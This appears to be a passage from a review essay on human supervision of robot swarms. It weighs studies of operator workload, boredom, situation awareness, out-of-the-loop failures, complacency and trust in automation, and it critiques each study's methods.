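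Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large jump startles operators into a mental reset, and many participants described big increases as surprising or stressful. However, they had predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from the baseline, and it moved less. They count the result as support for their hypothesis because the jump overrode the effects of small changes, but they proposed the reset only after seeing the data. The effects of small changes may also arise because people who rate one short clip after another stay close to their last answer, which would raise ratings after a larger swarm and lower them after a smaller one. Hunt and colleagues describe the first study's results as modest, and they report no significance tests.

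Hunt and colleagues advise designers to add robots in small steps and remove them in large ones. If that also holds for other changes in workload, a flexible system should hand work back to the operator gradually but could take much of it away at once. However, a seven-second clip is weak evidence for such a rule, and the participants gave no orders. Hunt and colleagues also acknowledge that software could do most of this kind of monitoring, leaving operators to assign tasks and deal with new problems.

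### Letting software draft the plan

The OFFSET team had to write its mission plan before the shift, and the commander had no practical way to change it once events made it outdated. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested software that plans during the mission. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, breaks each job into steps. Formal rules keep the jobs in a permitted order, such as rescuing people before fighting fires, and a scheduler assigns the steps to robots. The operator confirms or corrects the results.

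Chen and colleagues had eighteen volunteers, three of them with professional expertise, handle simulated emergencies at a chemical plant at three levels of difficulty, both with the software and with fully manual planning. With the software, the average number of interactions with the swarm fell from 3.49 to 0.79, and workload ratings on the NASA-TLX questionnaire fell by an average of 49%. In a further test with real robots, the ratings fell from 7.5 to 3.3, or 56%. Every participant also had a lower peak heart rate with the software.

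The abstract calls the 49% a reduction in "physiological stress", but according to the results section it comes from the questionnaire. The estimates that Chen and colleagues link to heart rate and skin conductance are much smaller, at 11.5% for cognitive workload and 11.2% for stress. The software probably made the job easier, since all these measures changed in the same direction.

Average plan quality also rose from 7.9 to 9.0, and non-specialists' planning time fell from 101 seconds to 48. Operators' heart rate and skin conductance still climbed when something unexpected happened, such as when the robots could not find the equipment for a job and the operator had to send them to search for it. Both measures stayed fairly steady when a job could start at once. A mission with this software can therefore still have surges in workload, though each one may demand less of the operator.

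The software cut the operator's workload, but the operator was still useful. In a separate test, when Chen and colleagues removed human checking, plan quality fell from 9.8 to 5.9 and the average number of finished tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of fixed autonomy, because the two conditions differed in what the software could do as well as in what it was allowed to decide. Manual operators had no automatic planner that they could have given more freedom. The experiment shows that a capable planner relieves the operator, which would be true whether the planner's autonomy was fixed or flexible. It also could not reveal much about underload, because the full missions described lasted about ten minutes, hardly long enough for operators to get bored. The real-robot test was also small, with eight robots and three operators.

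### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Boredom takes longer to study. People get worse at noticing rare events during a long watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, describes military drone missions as often monotonous, leaving operators tired, bored and easily distracted. Wohleber also cites a drone experiment by Gunn and colleagues that found this decrement.

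Researchers disagree about why operators' attention lapses. Peter Hancock blames the typical laboratory display, which bores people and takes away their sense of control, but real workplaces need not copy that display. Joel Warm and colleagues argued that automation makes lapses more likely however good the display is, because people then watch the system instead of controlling it. If they are right, operators of highly autonomous swarms will tend to become inattentive, whereas Hancock's view implies that a better interface could prevent much of the problem without changing the swarm's level of autonomy.

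Hart's thesis reports the main experiment on long, quiet drone missions. Mary Cummings, who supervised the thesis, published the journal account with Mastracchio and colleagues as *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), so the two publications count as one piece of evidence. Participants were distracted for almost half of the four-hour session and became less able to keep their attention on the task as it went on. According to the abstract, their reaction times to events also "generally decreased", which, taken literally, means that they responded faster as they became less attentive.

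Hart found that people who kept their attention on the task did better, especially at tracking targets. The top performer gave the task at least partial attention for most of the session. But the second-best performer scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the time. He checked the system at intervals and gave it just enough attention to help when needed. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session.

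Cummings and colleagues conclude that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently. In PsyPost's *Driving drones can be a drag*, Cummings describes the problem as getting people to "pay attention enough, at the right time". Their conclusion is plausible, but the behaviour of a few top performers cannot establish it, because those people may instead have been good enough at the task to do well despite looking elsewhere.

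A more basic limitation is that every participant had very little to do. The experiment can show how people behave when underloaded, and which of them cope best, but not how much better they would have done with a moderate workload. It is therefore much stronger evidence that people with too little to do stop paying attention than that their performance suffers as a result.

Alerts may help some operators who have too little to do. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues (2012) had each participant supervise several simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions, one with alerts and one without. The results suggest that alerts can help operators who are distracted much of the time but may not suit those who can concentrate for long periods. Like a fixed level of autonomy, an alert schedule set in advance for everyone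 could not allow for these differences between operators.

None of these experiments on boredom used a swarm. The Coventry experiment used road vehicles, and Hart's participants supervised a handful of vehicles (four drones, according to PsyPost). Hart's set-up resembled a swarm in that its planning software was decentralised, but four drones do not flock or break into fragments. Among the swarm studies, OFFSET used a measure that could easily miss underload, and Hunt's clips and Chen's missions were too short to produce boredom.

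The claim that a highly autonomous swarm will underload its operator is therefore an inference from other kinds of supervision. It may well be correct, because watching a screen for four quiet hours is likely to be dull whatever the screen shows. But a hundred moving robots could hold an operator's attention for longer than four drones do, or tire the operator sooner, and nobody has run a four-hour experiment with a swarm to find out. Because of neglect benevolence, such an experiment would also need to distinguish operators who have stopped paying attention from those who are rightly leaving the swarm alone.

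### Is a steady workload better?

A 2020 experiment by Devlin, Moacdieh and colleagues, *Transitions Between Low and High Levels of Mental Workload can Improve Multitasking*, suggests that some variation in an operator's workload could be better than keeping it constant to avoid harmful extremes.

In the study, 21 students watched up to 16 video feeds from simulated drones. Their main task was to spot targets. About every 20 seconds they also had to do something else, such as answer a message, fix a fuel leak or steer a drone away from a forbidden area. Each feed was active for ten seconds at a time, with three to five feeds active at once at low workload and 13 to 16 at high workload.

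Each student completed four 15-minute sessions. In two, workload stayed low or high throughout. In the other two, it rose from low to high five times, either gradually or suddenly. The table shows average accuracy across all tasks.

| Workload during the phase | Constant session | Gradual rises | Sudden rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 85.8% | 92.7% | 95.8% |
| High | 73.0% | 82.3% | 81.6% |

The students were more accurate in the alternating sessions at both levels of workload. They also mostly responded faster, although they were slower to spot targets in the quiet phases before gradual rises in workload. Devlin and colleagues think that a change in workload prompts people to reconsider how much effort the task needs. In the earlier research they review, some studies found that such changes harm performance, some that they help and some that they make no difference.

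Practice could also explain the improvement. Every student did the two constant sessions on the first day, after five minutes of training, and the two alternating sessions on the second. The researchers varied the order of sessions within each day and found no significant effect, but this did not measure how much the students improved from one day to the next. A gain of seven to ten percentage points seems quite possible for people who had already spent half an hour on the task.

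The experiment also had no session with a constant, moderate workload, such as eight feeds, so it doesn't show whether alternating between low and high workloads is better than a moderate one. It shows only that alternating was better than a constantly low or constantly high workload. Even the low setting, with another small task every 20 seconds, was far busier than Hart's long missions.

Still, the result complicates the case against fixed autonomy. The drones' level of autonomy was the same in all four sessions, and workload changed only because the number of active feeds did. The alternating sessions thus resembled a mission with fixed autonomy and changing demands, which is the situation that flexible autonomy is supposed to improve. If the benefit of alternation is real, software that kept workload constant could remove it. Reducing the peaks would still make sense, since accuracy in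 the alternating sessions was 10 to 14 percentage points lower in the busy phases than in the quiet ones.

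## Does a more autonomous swarm leave the operator less aware of what is happening?

Operators can have a comfortable workload and still lose track of the swarm. To stay aware of events, they need time to look at the displays, and low autonomy may leave them too little. They also need a reason to work out what the displays mean, which they may lack when the swarm is highly autonomous.

When a swarm of 100 robots has a low level of autonomy, an operator who is steering six of them around a collapsed wall cannot watch the other 94. Requests from the robots also interrupt the operator's work. Hussein and Abbass cite research in which people took a long time to regain awareness of their main task after an interruption.

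At a high level of autonomy, the operator has time to watch the swarm but less need to understand what is happening. An operator who chooses the robots' route has to find out where they are, what is in the way and where each street leads, while one who watches the swarm choose doesn't have to. Hussein and Abbass write that people in this position become more like observers than supervisors, and are much less able to step in when the system fails.

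More autonomy doesn't always free the operator's attention, because following the whole mission can require combining a lot of information from different sources. The operator could therefore be overloaded and have little idea why the swarm is doing what it does.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

A person controlling a machine repeats a loop of observing, deciding, acting and seeing the result. When automation decides and acts, the person is outside the loop. People who oversee an automated system tend to be worse at taking over when it fails than people who have been doing the task themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

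Suppose that in the earthquake search, a fault stops the robots from sharing records of the streets they have searched. They keep moving, so the map looks normal. An operator who had been assigning the streets would probably notice when robots entered a street for the second time. One who had only been watching might take ten minutes to notice, and would then have to work out which streets the robots had covered before giving a useful order. Sixty robots repeating searches for ten minutes waste ten hours of robot time, and they waste more while the operator does this.

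The classic experiment on the problem is reported in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to give advice or make decisions. The program then failed. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the loss of awareness depended on how much control people had kept while the program was working. Other researchers later reanalysed the data as rankings and found a correlation of −0.84 between the degree of automation and awareness, where −1 would mean that awareness fell with every increase in automation. The correlation between the degree of automation and performance after the failure was also −0.84.

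Endsley and Kiris considered several possible explanations, including that people had stopped paying attention, trusted the program too much, or received less feedback from it. They concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, meaning that people took in information without using it to make decisions. If they are right, telling swarm operators to concentrate will not fully solve the problem, because even an attentive watcher understands less than someone who has to decide. Leaving the operator some real decisions might help more. However, they studied a navigation task with one program, and the harm they measured was slower decisions.

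### Evidence from robots

In *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017) studied how teams of people and robots decide who does what, and when. As the robot took over more of these decisions, participants became less aware of what their team was doing. Hussein and Abbass cite this result as evidence that high autonomy could harm operators' awareness in swarms.

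The people in such a team also do some of the tasks themselves, which takes some of their attention. A swarm operator who only supervises has more time to watch, and so might lose less awareness. But a swarm has far more actions to keep track of than a small team does.

Gombolay and colleagues found in earlier work that people preferred to let the robot do the scheduling, and that the team performed better when it did. An operator who can adjust the swarm's autonomy may therefore choose a level that leaves them less aware of what is happening, and may be satisfied with the results until something goes wrong.

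Low awareness can also lead operators to use more autonomy. *Influence of situation awareness on control allocation for remote robots* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2013) reports two sets of experiments in which people controlling a remote robot could choose between autonomy modes. When their awareness was poor, they relied more on the robot's autonomy, and performance fell even when the automation was working reliably. With a swarm, an operator who has lost track of the robots could hand over more decisions, lose track of those too, and so hand over still more. The finding also means that researchers who only observe operators could find low awareness alongside high autonomy even if the autonomy didn't cause it.

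A study led by Jennifer Riley, which Hussein and Abbass cite, has the same problem. It found that people with better awareness were better at monitoring. Better awareness may have improved their monitoring, but people who monitor carefully will also be more aware of what is happening.

Keeping control does not guarantee awareness either. Riley, Murphy and Endsley (2006), in *Situation Awareness in the Control of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, list what the operator of a remote ground vehicle must know, including where it is, what it is doing, whether it is working properly, how the surroundings affect it and how its actions serve the mission. They cite a 2003 study of simulated search and rescue, in which most problems in navigating robots came from not knowing these things. In related work, Yanco and Drury (2004) found that operators spent an average of 30% of their time only on gaining or regaining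 awareness, even though the search was urgent. In the queue model, this would take up almost half of a 70% workload limit before the operator handled any requests.

### What 18 experiments show together

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. By their definition, a system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, or if it does any of these with less human involvement.

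Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe a trade-off they call the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. A higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but worsens performance when the automation fails.

The table shows the average rank correlations in the meta-analysis. A value of +1 would mean that the outcome rose with every increase in automation, and −1 would mean that it fell with every increase.

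| Outcome | Experiments | Correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in normal operation is the best supported of these results, while the evidence on awareness is much more mixed. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. On average, awareness fell, but the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049) in a one-sided test, which checks only for a fall. A test for a change in either direction would not have met the usual 0.05 threshold.

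Some of the experiments also did not measure awareness directly. The meta-analysis counted certain errors, such as following wrong advice from the automation, as signs of low awareness. People may make that error because they do not know what is happening, but they may also know what is happening and trust the automation more than themselves.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports one of the two experiments in which awareness rose. In it, 30 people worked with different divisions of labour between person and computer, and the automation failed several times. People were more aware when the computer selected the options, but they recovered from failures less well when it had been carrying out the options. The effects therefore depended on which job the computer took over, as well as how much it did.

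The other was a 2004 experiment by David Kaber and Endsley, and published accounts of its result conflict. Gombolay and colleagues say it found lower awareness at higher levels of automation, whereas the meta-analysis lists a weak positive correlation of 0.26 between the two. If Gombolay and colleagues are right, the evidence that automation reduces awareness is a little stronger than the average suggests.

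These results do not test the claim that awareness falls at both very low and very high autonomy. A rank correlation detects a steady rise or fall, so it could be close to zero either because autonomy had no effect or because awareness was highest at a middle level. The four experiments that found no change are consistent with both explanations. The manual conditions were also probably easier to manage than manual control of a swarm, which would overwhelm anybody. The claim about low autonomy therefore rests mainly on what researchers know about overload in general.

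### Does it matter which decisions the operator keeps?

Onnasch and colleagues found no medium degree of automation that gave the best balance. Each step towards more automation seemed to add some risk after a failure. Designers have often favoured a middle level, and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the usual assumption that this works best because it provides some of the benefits while keeping the person partly in the loop.

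They did find that performance after a failure seemed to suffer especially when automation went from analysing information to choosing or recommending actions. In the six experiments where the more automated version took this step, the correlation between automation and performance after a failure was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. They suggest that choosing actions themselves keeps people aware in a way that reading a computer's analysis does not.

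That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure. One was *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, in which awareness fell as well. In the other, performance after the failure got worse without a measured change in awareness. Both came from researchers who worked on the meta-analysis, so an independent replication would be valuable. The result also fits poorly with the experiment in which awareness was higher when the computer selected the options.

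If the step is real, it creates a problem for swarms, because the robots set their own movements and a designer cannot keep the operator involved in every choice of action. The designer can still decide which choices matter most. In the earthquake search, the operator might leave spacing and routes to the robots but keep the decision to begin a retrieval. To decide well, the operator has to know which robots are nearby and what else they could be doing.

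High autonomy can still be the better choice even if it makes the team perform worse after failures. Suppose that high autonomy lets the team retrieve two more people an hour while everything works, but that the team retrieves five fewer people after each failure than it would with a better-informed operator. High autonomy is then better as long as failures are more than two and a half hours apart. The operator's awareness matters much more if failures are common or if a single one can end the mission.

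### The control-room dispute

Most participants in the meta-analysis were students, and only three of the 18 experiments used experts. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the meta-analysis's predictions with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computer system helped the crews work through their operating procedures. It had one manual version and three increasingly automated ones.

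Awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in awareness scores. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the expected effects on workload or on performance when something failed. They advise designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work. In an earlier exchange with Kaber, they had argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that experiments are therefore a poor basis for predicting performance in any reasonably complex system.

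Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. Their main objection is that the fault was in the plant rather than in the automation. A relief valve stuck open, but the system that guided the crews through the procedures did not break down or give bad advice. More automation might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, even if it would leave the same crew worse off when the automation went wrong.

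A swarm can fail in either way. If rubble blocks a street, the problem is in the environment, and an operator whose swarm handles the routine work may have more time to notice and respond. If the swarm starts to classify people as heaps of clothes, the automation itself is wrong, and an operator who has stopped looking at the pictures is less likely to notice. The nuclear experiment is mostly informative about the first case. The two cases overlapped somewhat, though, because the stuck valve also kept the procedure system from moving to its next step, so from the crew's point of view the automation had stopped working.

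Wickens and colleagues also doubt that Jamieson and Skraaning measured awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. SAGAT would have tested whether operators knew such facts when they mattered. The defence of the questionnaire is that the stuck valve caused trouble repeatedly during each scenario, so crews had to keep thinking about it, and that freezing a realistic simulation disrupts the work. That is a good reason not to use SAGAT, but ratings of importance still do not show whether operators knew the plant's current state.

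With only eight crews, the lack of an effect on performance is hard to interpret. The two researchers later added data from two more scenarios and again found no effect on response time or performance, which answers much of the objection about sample size. The added data do not address the concerns about the questionnaire or the lack of any measure of routine performance. Without such a measure, nobody can compare the benefits of automation with its drawbacks. As Wickens and colleagues point out, the operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. These reports may be accurate, or the operators may simply have disliked an unfamiliar system.

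In another set of experiments on nuclear procedures, Qing Tao (2021) compared paper, electronic and more automated computer-based versions for use in emergencies. At the high level of automation, operators performed well and had a lower mental workload, but they were less aware of the situation. The nuclear setting therefore cannot by itself explain why Jamieson and Skraaning found a rise in awareness.

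Defenders of the lumberjack effect also point to accidents among professionals. In 2019, Valerie Gawron compiled a list of 26 accidents and incidents related to aircraft automation, and by one classification 58% of them involved out-of-the-loop or awareness problems. These cases show that trained pilots can lose awareness in real work, but they can't be used to estimate how often automation has that effect, because the list leaves out the flights on which automation gave the crew time to notice a problem.

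Both results could be true under different conditions. Automation frees attention, which people can use to learn more about the system or to do something else. Awareness would then tend to rise when the operator has a clear display and no other task, and to fall when other work needs attention or the automation has worked well for a long time. A swarm operator's awareness may depend mainly on what else they have to do. In the earthquake search, the operator is also flying a drone, so any attention the swarm frees could easily go to the drone.

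The number of failures in an experiment also matters. People are often poor at detecting an automated system's first failure and better at detecting later ones. Participants who see several failures in one session soon learn to expect them. Operators of a swarm that has worked faultlessly for months would probably be less prepared for a failure than most participants in these experiments.

### Why a swarm is hard to read

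None of these experiments used a swarm, and an attentive operator may find a swarm harder to understand than a power plant or a single robot. Looking at each of a hundred robots on a map for half a second takes 50 seconds. If the robots move at one metre per second, the first could by then be about 50 metres from where the operator saw it.

An operator therefore has to read the swarm as a group, but similar patterns can have different causes. Thirty robots packed into a courtyard may be gathering around a victim or blocking each other at the exit. A scattered swarm may have broken up, or it may be halfway through a change of formation and best left alone. The operator can easily perceive these patterns, but understanding them requires information that the map does not show, such as which neighbours each robot can detect and which local rule it is following.

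Anticipating the swarm's movement is even harder. When a team is centrally planned, the display can show the operator where each robot will go next. A flock has no such plan, so software has to predict its movement by simulating the robots, and the prediction will be wrong if the simulation leaves out an obstacle that they are about to meet.

The predictive display that Walker and colleagues tested recovered most of the targets that operators had lost to the communication delay, while the swarm's level of autonomy stayed the same. This shows that a designer can improve a swarm operator's performance by changing only what the operator sees. However, Walker and colleagues counted targets and did not measure awareness, so the display may have helped people time their orders without giving them a better overall understanding.

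Hussein and Abbass similarly note that a system can change how it displays information, how much it shows and in how much detail, and that studies have linked these choices to differences in awareness, workload, trust and performance. Desai and colleagues concluded from their experiments that robot interfaces need to give operators good awareness. In aviation, *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) describes cases in which the automation's state or behaviour was unclear to the crew. In some of these, the automation did what its designers intended and the flight still ran into trouble. A swarm could surprise its operator in the same way if every robot followed its rules correctly but the group still went to the wrong place.

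Showing the operator more detail does not always help, because a display with a dot for every robot is complete but takes too long to read. A single outline around the swarm is quick to read but hides any robots that have stopped inside it. A display could combine an outline with a marker for any group that is moving much less than its neighbours, but then the operator depends on software to decide what is unusual. If that software fails at the same time as the swarm, the display will look normal when the operator most needs a warning.

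Poor displays can also hide the effect of autonomy in an experiment. If participants cannot understand the swarm at any level of autonomy, their awareness scores will be low throughout, and the researchers may wrongly conclude that autonomy makes no difference. A fair test would combine at least two levels of autonomy with at least two displays. Its questions would also need to cover the state of the swarm as a whole, such as whether a third of the robots have lost contact, because an operator may be well informed without knowing where robot 47 is. In one swarm experiment, the trust of passive monitors tracked the swarm's performance slightly better than that of more active participants, which hints that watching does not necessarily leave people badly informed.

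Timing matters especially when autonomy is flexible. If a system lowers the swarm's autonomy when the swarm gets into difficulty, the operator has to make new decisions just when they may understand the situation least. Kaber and Endsley's experiment varied the level of automation over time. According to Gombolay and colleagues, participants did not find the more automated periods less demanding, because they were also monitoring the automation. Operators may therefore be tired as well as poorly informed when decisions are handed back to them. Handing decisions back in small steps, much as Hunt and colleagues advise for adding robots, would give operators time to catch up, but a swarm blocking the only exit from a courtyard may need an order at once.

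## Do operators stop checking a swarm that usually works?

Operators may misunderstand a swarm even while watching it, but once they stop looking, they have little chance of noticing a fault. Complacency tends to develop over a run of successes. Suppose that early in the earthquake search, the operator opens every picture the robots have classed as rubble to check for people. The first fifty show only rubble. The operator also has a drone to fly, so they start opening one picture in five, then one in twenty. Skipping a picture saves a few seconds and seems harmless, because the operator never sees the mistakes in pictures they don't open. If dust then settles on the cameras and the robots start missing people, the operator still trusts them because the first fifty pictures were classed correctly.

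Competing tasks matter as much as trust, because an operator with nothing else to do has less reason to skip a picture. Hussein and colleagues add that high workload and fatigue can contribute to complacency.

### When checking less makes sense

Checking takes time, so an operator should check a reliable swarm less often than an unreliable one. A simple model, again only an illustration, shows how much less. Let c be the cost of one check, λ the number of faults per minute, and K the loss for each minute that a fault goes unnoticed. If the operator checks every T minutes and always recognises a fault, the average fault lasts T/2 minutes before the operator finds it. The total cost per minute is then

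cost = c/T + λKT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2c / λK).

Suppose each check reduces the team's output by 1 unit, an unnoticed fault reduces it by 2 units a minute, and a fault occurs every 100 minutes on average. To minimize the total loss, the operator should check every 10 minutes. If faults occur only every 400 minutes, the best interval is 20 minutes, so a swarm that is four times as reliable still needs half as many checks. Checking every 20 minutes would therefore be complacent with the first swarm but not with the second.

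The best interval between checks also depends on the operator's other work. If a surge in that work makes the operator's attention four times as valuable, c is four times as high and the best interval doubles. An operator who checks less often when busy is therefore not necessarily complacent.

Complacency also differs from automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's advice over other evidence, even when that evidence is correct. An operator who never opens the pictures classed as rubble is complacent. One who opens a picture, sees a heap of clothes and still confirms it as a victim because the robots classed it as one shows automation bias. In one study of pilots, all those who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so, although they said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle. Some researchers treat the two as forms of the same problem,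 because both can arise from too much trust. But the remedies may differ, since a reminder to look at the pictures will not help someone who looks and then defers to the robots.

### Constant and variable reliability

The complacency experiment that Hussein and colleagues cite is from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which reports two experiments with 40 participants. Over four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator, participants did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to notice.

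The routine's reliability was the percentage of malfunctions it detected. This stayed low or high throughout for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine varied. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied.

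This result is hard to explain as people rationing their attention sensibly. The constant condition included routines that were unreliable throughout, and people who were only weighing the benefits of checking against the effort should have watched those closely. The single-task result also shows that people could see the failures when they had time to look. However, Parasuraman and colleagues measured detection, which is only indirect evidence of how often people checked.

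In the experiment's multitask sessions, the routine did the same job throughout in both conditions, so its autonomy was fixed for everyone. People whose routine varied in reliability still did much better. The experiment therefore shows that complacency can occur under fixed autonomy, but not that fixed autonomy causes it. Designers could hardly copy the more successful condition, because they would have to make a swarm unreliable for ten minutes at a time.

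Later research supports the basic effect, though not uniformly. Bailey and Scerbo found in 2007 that people monitored a highly reliable system less as its reliability rose, to an extent the researchers considered inappropriate. Other studies suggest that operators adjust their monitoring well. The effect also appears in professionals. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air traffic controllers used a device that warned of potential conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When it failed near the end, considerably fewer of them detected the conflict than when controllers had been detecting conflicts manually. In a 1998 study, pilots with about 440 hours of flight experience detected more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups showed signs of complacency.

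### Ten minutes of manual control

If complacency comes from leaving a task to the automation for too long, giving the task back to the operator for a while might cure it. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had considered this approach in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, which presents adaptive automation as a possible way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing costs such as complacency.

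Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this directly in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Participants again did tracking and fuel management by hand while automation monitored the engines, this time over three 30-minute sessions. The groups were treated differently in the middle of the second session.

- In the model-based group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes and then returned it to the automation.
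- In the performance-based group, only people whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard took over.
- In the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

All the groups were poor at detecting failures during their first 40 minutes with the automation. Both adaptive groups then controlled the engine task manually for ten minutes, and they detected significantly more failures after the automation took it over again.

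This is much better evidence for flexible autonomy than the 1993 experiment, because the researchers changed who did the task. The model-based result is the more convincing of the two, because everyone in that group took over regardless of their score. People selected for poor monitoring would probably have improved somewhat anyway, since a bad score is usually partly bad luck.

It's less clear why manual control helped. Looking for malfunctions may have made people better at recognising them, or the handover may have reminded them that the engines were still their responsibility. If people only need a reminder, a message on the screen might work as well, and the level of autonomy could stay fixed. To find out, researchers would need to compare a manual period with a reminder or a short break.

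To get this benefit, participants had to do three tasks by hand during the ten-minute manual period. The experiment followed them for at most another 40 minutes of automation, so it cannot show whether one manual period would be enough for a longer mission. A later study, *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, examined repeated five-minute returns to manual control, separated by about 20 minutes of automation. On that schedule, the operator would do the task by hand for a fifth of the mission.

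### Following a swarm's advice

Swarm researchers have mostly studied trust and reliance rather than complacency. In one experiment, 32 people supervised a swarm of drones that searched for objects and recommended whether to collect each one. When the swarm was more reliable, people accepted more of its good recommendations but rejected fewer of its bad ones. Trust explained a significant part of the link between reliability and reliance, which fits the idea that reliability increases trust and trust makes people follow the swarm. But the researchers manipulated only reliability, so the evidence that trust makes people follow the swarm is correlational.

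The drop in correct rejections may be a reasonable trade-off for accepting good advice, even though it looks like complacency. Suppose a swarm makes 100 recommendations. If 40 are wrong and the operator rejects 70% of those, 12 mistakes get through. If only 10 are wrong and the operator rejects just 40% of them, six get through, which is half as many even though the operator catches a smaller share.

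The experiment may also have tested automation bias more than complacency, because the swarm showed operators each recommendation and required a decision. Operators would probably have answered faster if they had stopped examining a reliable swarm's recommendations, but reliability had no significant effect on response time.

Another swarm experiment, also with 32 participants, suggests that the effects of trust depend on its source. It varied the swarm's reliability and its transparency, meaning how well people could see the basis for its actions. Trust from either source was associated with more reliance and faster responses. But people whose trust came from reliability correctly rejected fewer bad recommendations, while those whose trust came from transparency rejected more. Explaining a swarm's actions may therefore increase operators' trust without making them careless, and designers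 can add explanations without changing the level of autonomy.

### Looking without noticing

The participants in the 1993 experiment could easily detect failures when they had nothing else to do, but swarm operators may not be able to, even if they look carefully.

Capiola, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Swarm Degradation*, repeated an experiment in which people watched 21 simulations of a flocking swarm, each 30 seconds long. A varying proportion of the robots degraded, meaning they stopped moving in agreement with the rest. Participants had to notice when this happened and estimate how many robots it affected. The original experiment found that the proportion of degraded robots influenced participants' answers, but not that their performance steadily improved or worsened as the proportion rose. The repeat confirmed that people "are not competent" at detecting or estimating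 degradation in this kind of task.

In *Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response* (2020), people judged whether faulty robots had affected a swarm in a series of three scenarios. Their accuracy was 55% in the first scenario, little better than chance, then 96% in the second and 89% in the third. The faulty robots' errors accumulated across the scenarios, which made them easier to see, and practice may also have helped. In a real search, an operator who has to wait for errors to accumulate notices the problem late.

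A swarm's appearance is a poor guide to how well it is working. *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms* reports that people tend to judge a swarm by its physical characteristics because they cannot clearly perceive its performance. In one foraging experiment, the swarms with the most degraded robots happened to collect the most targets, yet participants were least willing to trust them in future. An operator who judges by appearance could intervene unnecessarily or fail to notice that a tidy-looking swarm is missing victims.

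Poor visibility also changes how often an operator should check. If each check reveals a fault only half the time, the best interval in the first example above falls from 10 minutes to about 6, because a fault may go unnoticed through several checks. This assumes that each check gives the operator a new chance to spot the fault. If the fault looks normal every time, extra checks won't help and the operator needs a better display. Capiola and colleagues found a possible basis for one. When software sorted the robots into clusters, the clusters correlated with the swarm's actual reliability, but the method needs more work before it can run during a mission.

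Experience may help as well. According to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, experienced pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones in the same swarm. This matters because one unreliable part can lower a person's trust in the whole system, which is called the pull-down effect. An operator prone to this effect would check a mostly sound swarm too much, the opposite of complacency.

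### Does lower trust lead to earlier action?

Noticing that a swarm has degraded is useful only if it changes what the operator does. In *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions* (2021), Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues had 23 people supervise a simulated swarm of 256 robots in six three-minute searches. One minute into each search, between 5% and 50% of the robots degraded. Participants saw a notice of the degradation on the display and could then change the swarm's heading once, at any time. They earned ten cents for each target the swarm found.

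| Robots degraded | Mean trustworthiness rating (1 to 5) | Mean time before changing the heading |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.67 | 33 seconds |
| 10% | 3.36 | 19 seconds |
| 15% | 3.27 | 25 seconds |
| 20% | 3.41 | 26 seconds |
| 25% | 3.12 | 29 seconds |
| 50% | 3.09 | 14 seconds |

The ratings and times at the two extremes differed in the direction Hamdan and colleagues expected, but neither effect was statistically significant. The pandemic cut recruitment short, leaving 23 participants, too few to detect a small effect. A later online experiment found that people were less willing to rely on more degraded swarms, after the researchers adjusted for how many targets each swarm collected.

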